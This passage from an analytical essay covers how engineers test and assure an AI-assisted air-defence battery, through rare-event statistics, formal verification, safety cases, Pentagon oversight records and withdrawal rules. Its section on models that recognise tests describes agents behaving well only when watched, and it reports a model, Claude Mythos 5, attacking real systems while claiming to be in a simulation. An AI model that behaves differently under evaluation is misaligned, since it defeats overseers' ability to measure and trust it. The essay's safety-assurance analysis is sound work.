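Importance sampling turns a search into an estimate. Testers make the dangerous cases common and then reduce the weight of each result to correct for having done so. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of a case *y* in real use and *q*(*y*) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate from *N* runs is

(1/*N*) × Σ Φ(*y*ᵢ) × *p*(*y*ᵢ)/*q*(*y*ᵢ),

where Φ is 1 for a wrongful engagement and 0 otherwise.

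Suppose that one track in 10,000 is an airliner with an electrical fault, and that the battery never fires wrongly on anything else. Testers could simulate only these airliners and give each failure a weight of 1/10,000. After 3,000 runs without a failure, they could say with 95% confidence that the battery fires on fewer than one in 1,000 of these airliners, which means it fires wrongly on fewer than one in ten million tracks overall. Testing on randomly drawn tracks would take 30 million runs without a failure to support the same claim.

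The method needs fewer test runs only because it relies on the testers' assumptions. If faults are ten times as common as they assumed, the true limit is ten times as high. If the battery also fires on a type of airliner that the testers left out, the estimate excludes those deaths. The method is most misleading when the test includes a route to failure but samples it too rarely. The estimate then looks low and stable until a run takes that route, and that run's huge weight makes the estimate jump.

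Language models make this harder because no short list of faults covers every way they could produce a forbidden sentence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some questions led to a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues found a way to estimate the probability of much rarer outputs. They adjust a copy of the model until it produces the unwanted output often, sample from the copy, and weight each sample by how much less likely the original was to produce it.

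They tried this on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently, some as rare as one in a billion. In the simplest setting, the method needed on average 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller of two models, with 128 samples per estimate, the typical error at the 95th percentile was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. If the estimate was one in ten million, the true probability could be one in 630,000, which would mean 0.16 wrongful engagements per campaign instead of 0.01. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the models armed forces want to use. Each estimate also applies to one fixed prompt, but the battery's agent would get a new prompt for every track.

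In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each prompt was to produce a bad output and found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. They used this trend to predict behaviour over up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. For the battery, a test on 100,000 tracks might therefore help predict behaviour on 100 million. This works only if the trend continues and the future tracks come from the same source as the tested ones, and an enemy can deliberately break the second condition by choosing the tracks.

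Most of these methods rely on simulation, and more runs cannot reveal failures caused by something the simulator leaves out. Suppose one track in a million involves such an omission, and the battery fires wrongly on a tenth of those tracks. Its real failure rate is then at least one in ten million, the maximum allowed, even if it never fails in the simulator. Testers therefore need real flights mainly to find out what the simulator is missing.

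### When old evidence stops applying

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the same version of the software. Under this rule, engineers who retrain the battery's classifier every week would need 30 million new trials every week. The rule applies even to an update that only corrects a fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, and that running the system for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix.

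Moving the battery to another theatre can do as much damage, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the battery fires wrongly on one in 100 million ordinary airliners and on one in 100,000 light aircraft flying low. If light aircraft make up 0.1% of the traffic, the overall rate is about one in 50 million, well within the limit. If the battery moves to a region where they make up 10%, the rate rises to about one in a million, which is ten times the limit.

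An assessor can still use some of the old evidence, and statisticians have worked out how much. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) presents a method, called conservative Bayesian inference, for new versions of a self-driving car and for old versions in new places. The assessor states a few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with all of them.

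*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies it to a car that has driven through a winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous and 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season. Given those beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less evidence because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer resembles winter.

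An exchange rate of about eight to one would help, but the battery's owners shouldn't expect to get it. That figure comes from an example with a failure rate of one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the battery's limit. The example also depends on having a good reason, such as weather records, to think the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. An army moving to a new front may not have such a reason, because the enemy there may have studied the battery's record on the old front.

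### Models that recognise a test

A difference between test and use can also come from the system itself, if it detects signs of a test and behaves differently. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Programmers wrote that software deliberately, but a learned system can develop the same behaviour if its training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests.

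Language models can often tell tests from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it.

Suppose the battery's agent recognises 90% of tests and never breaks a rule in those, but otherwise breaks a rule one time in 1,000. Testers would measure a rate of one in 10,000, and the rate in the field would be ten times higher. If the agent recognised every test, it could pass all 30 million trials and still break a rule one time in 1,000 in the field. Running more trials wouldn't help, because the agent would recognise those too. It is just as dangerous for an agent to mistake real use for a test. Claude Mythos 5 attacked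 real systems while writing that it was in a simulation.

Live tests of air defence use target drones, which often fly straight over an empty range and carry equipment that makes them easier to track. A classifier could learn to recognise the drone instead of the threat, without any suspicion or intention.

The best remedy is to make the test the same as real operation. In shadow operation, engineers can connect the battery to its radar where it will serve, leave the launcher disconnected, and compare the agent's decisions with the crew's and with what each aircraft turned out to be. The agent must not be able to tell whether the launcher is connected, so the engineers should put the switch where the agent's software can't read it.

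### Proofs about neural networks

A proof covers every input in a defined range, including those no tester would try. The best-known examples involve ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its rules originally filled a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers compressed an early version of the table into 45 small neural networks, and then needed to know whether the compression had introduced dangerous advice.

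In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could answer some of these questions. Each network has 300 units that output either zero or their own input, whichever is larger. Once you fix which units output zero, the network becomes a linear function that standard methods can check exactly, but there are 2^300 ways to fix them. Reluplex avoids checking most of these by splitting a case in two only when it has to. It proved, for example, that the networks it checked never output "clear of conflict" within a specified range of situations where another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It also found inputs for which some networks broke other rules.

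These proofs are about single pieces of advice. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined what happens when an aircraft follows the advice over a whole encounter. Even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that only flies straight, they found encounters that ended in collision. The system was therefore unsafe, even though researchers had spent five years proving statements about its networks.

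Later tools handle much bigger networks. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's yearly competition from 2021 to 2024, can verify image classifiers with millions of parameters, but large language models have thousands of times more. The tool usually proves certified robustness, which has all the limits described earlier. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that a proof can also fail on a real computer, because rounding errors can produce wrong answers on inputs that a verifier had declared safe.

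For the battery, the main obstacle is probably expressing the property to be proved, rather than the size of the network. ACAS Xu was a good subject because its networks take a few measurements, such as distance and speed, and engineers can define the dangerous situations in terms of them. They could likewise prove that a small network never proposes firing on a track slower than some speed, but the run-time filter can enforce that rule with one comparison. No check that simple can enforce "never propose firing on an airliner", and nobody can define that rule in terms of radar returns either.

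### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending proof to all kinds of AI systems, an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof might show only that a violation is unlikely. For the battery, it could show that the chance of a wrongful engagement stays below 1% in any campaign the world model describes.

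Critics object to the condition "if the world model is right". Andrew Dickson argued in an essay the same year that a proof about symbols gives strong assurance about the physical world only if the symbols describe it accurately, and that nobody has such a description for most threats people care about. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point in 1993. They thought better techniques would reduce errors in the proofs but would still leave a mismatch between the formal description and reality.

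The proposal's supporters don't claim that anyone can prove the world model correct. They reply that experts can inspect it, which they can't do with what a neural network has learned, that it can include its own uncertainty, and that a monitor can trigger the safe fallback when events stop matching it. This is a fair reply for much of engineering, but the battery's world model would have the same weakness as its simulator. Modellers could describe an interceptor's flight accurately, but they would have to guess how pilots and enemies behave, and the proof would depend on those guesses. If they instead allowed the enemy to do anything, the verifier would reject every policy except never firing. Faster theorem-proving software helps the verifier, but the battery's difficulty is with the world model.

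### A safety case for the battery

No single kind of evidence is enough, so engineers combine several in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It breaks one large claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and should list whatever would prove the claim wrong.

The main claim about the battery is that it will cause fewer than 0.01 wrongful engagements per campaign, on average. Its engineers might set aside half of this allowance, 0.005, for the 250 or so civilian aircraft that the written conditions did not protect in the earlier example with emergencies. The classifier and operator together may then fire on at most one in 50,000 of these aircraft. By the rule of three, showing that they meet this limit takes 150,000 trials without a wrongful engagement.

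The other half could cover errors in the data behind the conditions. Suppose that an out-of-date corridor map would expose 1,000 more airliners, and that the battery would fire on one in 1,000 of those. The outdated map would then cause one wrongful engagement on average, so to stay within this half, the map can be wrong in at most one campaign in 200. The engineers can add the two halves even if the failures are related, whereas multiplying the miss rates of two checks is valid only if the checks fail independently.

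| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The filter blocks every launch that the written conditions forbid | Proof that the program evaluates them before each launch; thousands of planted orders | A second route to the launcher |
| The map is wrong in at most one campaign in 200 | Daily comparison with civil air traffic control | Loss of the link; a corridor change that nobody reports |
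| The battery fires on at most one in 50,000 of the other civilian aircraft | 150,000 clean trials with airliners in distress | A simulator that omits real emergencies; an enemy that imitates them |
| The evidence still applies | Same software, same theatre, recent shadow operation | An update, a move, a new enemy tactic |

The claim in the third row has the weakest support. The number of trials needed has fallen from 30 million to 150,000, but nobody has recordings of 150,000 airliners in distress, so the evidence has to come from a simulator. A reviewer who sees this can demand a design change, such as letting the battery fire by itself only at objects that fall faster than any aircraft can fly. The third claim would then no longer depend on the classifier for automatic launches, and an operator with independent evidence would have to decide about everything else.

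Littlewood and Strigini calculated that combining a supplier's good record with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence in a system than either does alone, but not dramatically more.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that it was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. The team that builds a system therefore shouldn't be the only one to judge its safety case, and a reviewer should get credit for finding a flaw in it.

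### What the Pentagon's records show

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending and performance for the US Congress, has examined how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, includes a survey of ten projects, with uses such as automatic target recognition. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from six of the projects had identified risks in using the system in operations. Officials from three didn't know whether anybody would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Officials from four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo.

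The four teams that had found no risks are more worrying than the six that had, because a team that has looked hard at a learned system should have found some. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the difference. The survey is also rather old, having run from June to August 2025, and GAO warned that its ten cases can't represent the department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). The staffing shortage is harder to discount. The division responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten posts, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and to define the role of its coordinating council, but had not carried them out by late October.

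An earlier report, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), covers weapons of all kinds. It found that the Pentagon's policies for its largest programmes mostly leave out four practices of successful companies: involving testers from the start, testing in repeated short cycles, using detailed digital copies of the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. According to GAO, all 13 of its recommendations were still open in March 2026, and the department's target dates for most of them ran from the end of 2026 to January 2028.

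GAO mainly objects that testing comes too late to speed up development, so following its advice wouldn't automatically make a weapon that uses machine learning safer. Short development cycles produce many versions, and test results from one version are weaker evidence about the next. Such cycles suit a system like the battery only if engineers can rerun most of the safety case automatically after every change.

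Meanwhile the department has reduced independent oversight. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and by law it approves the test plans for major programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to drop any function that the law doesn't require and to cut its civilian staff. The order left it with 46 people, about half as many as before. In November 2025 another memo directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. GAO had already finished its draft by then, so it did not assess the memo's effects.

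Hegseth explained the reasoning in a speech at SpaceX in January 2026. He said military AI will be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay can kill people. When the Scud hit the barracks at Dhahran in 1991, the Army had already written a correction for the Patriot's timing error, but the new software didn't reach the base until the next day. A rule requiring 30 million trials before every update would have delayed it much longer.

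But Dhahran is an argument for correcting a known fault quickly, which is different from fielding a system whose faults nobody has measured. "Imperfect alignment" could mean a clumsy summary or a missile fired at an airliner. To say that the risks of delay outweigh it, somebody needs to estimate roughly how often each would happen, and the offices that could do so are losing staff. For software that can't cause a high-regret action, Hegseth is probably right that months of committee meetings do more harm than good. For the battery, nobody can judge his claim without the tests it is meant to justify shortening.

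### Monitoring and withdrawal

No test can settle the matter beforehand, so the owners have to keep collecting evidence after the battery enters service. They can't wait for wrongful engagements, so they need to track a more frequent event that warns of them, such as the classifier wrongly flagging an innocent aircraft. In the earlier example, this happens about ten times in every 10,000 tracks, and the filter or the operator is supposed to stop each launch. If these errors are independent and their rate hasn't changed, 20 or more would occur in about one of every 290 periods of 10,000 tracks, so a count of 20 is a reasonable signal that something has changed. The probability of reaching that count in one period is 53% if the error rate has doubled and 98% if it has tripled.

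That signal covers only the errors a later check catches. When the same bad data misleads the classifier, the filter and the operator, the count stays normal. So someone should also sample tracks at random each day, including ones the battery ignored, and identify them from records the battery never uses.

Owners can limit the harm from what they don't yet know by extending the battery's authority in stages. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a battery with a clean record of 100,000 tracks in shadow operation a 99% chance of handling the next 1,000 without a wrongful engagement. Its commander might allow automatic fire for those 1,000 tracks, review the results and then allow it for slightly more. This controls the risk of each stage but not the total. After about 70 such stages, the record would have doubled and the chance of at least one wrongful engagement during them would be about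 even, unless other evidence showed the battery to be safer than its record alone suggests.

The owners should write the conditions for withdrawal before the first launch, when nobody is yet defending a decision. For the battery, automatic fire might end when:

- the count of caught errors reaches its limit, or the monitoring itself stops;
- anybody changes the classifier, the filter or the radar software;
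- the battery moves, or the mix of aircraft overhead changes by more than a set amount;
- intelligence reports that the enemy has captured a similar battery or is imitating civilian traffic;
- any battery with the same software makes a wrongful engagement.

The last condition should apply even if the event looks like bad luck. If the true rate of wrongful engagements were one in ten million, the chance of one occurring in a campaign would be 1%. If the rate were one in 100,000, the chance would be 63%. One wrongful engagement therefore multiplies the odds of the worse rate by about 63. The commander should stop relying on the original claim until somebody has explained what happened.

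Withdrawal here means returning to manual fire, because a city under attack can't switch its defences off. The battery should regain the authority to fire by itself only with a new safety case for the corrected version. Its clean record from before the correction counts for much less in that new safety case.
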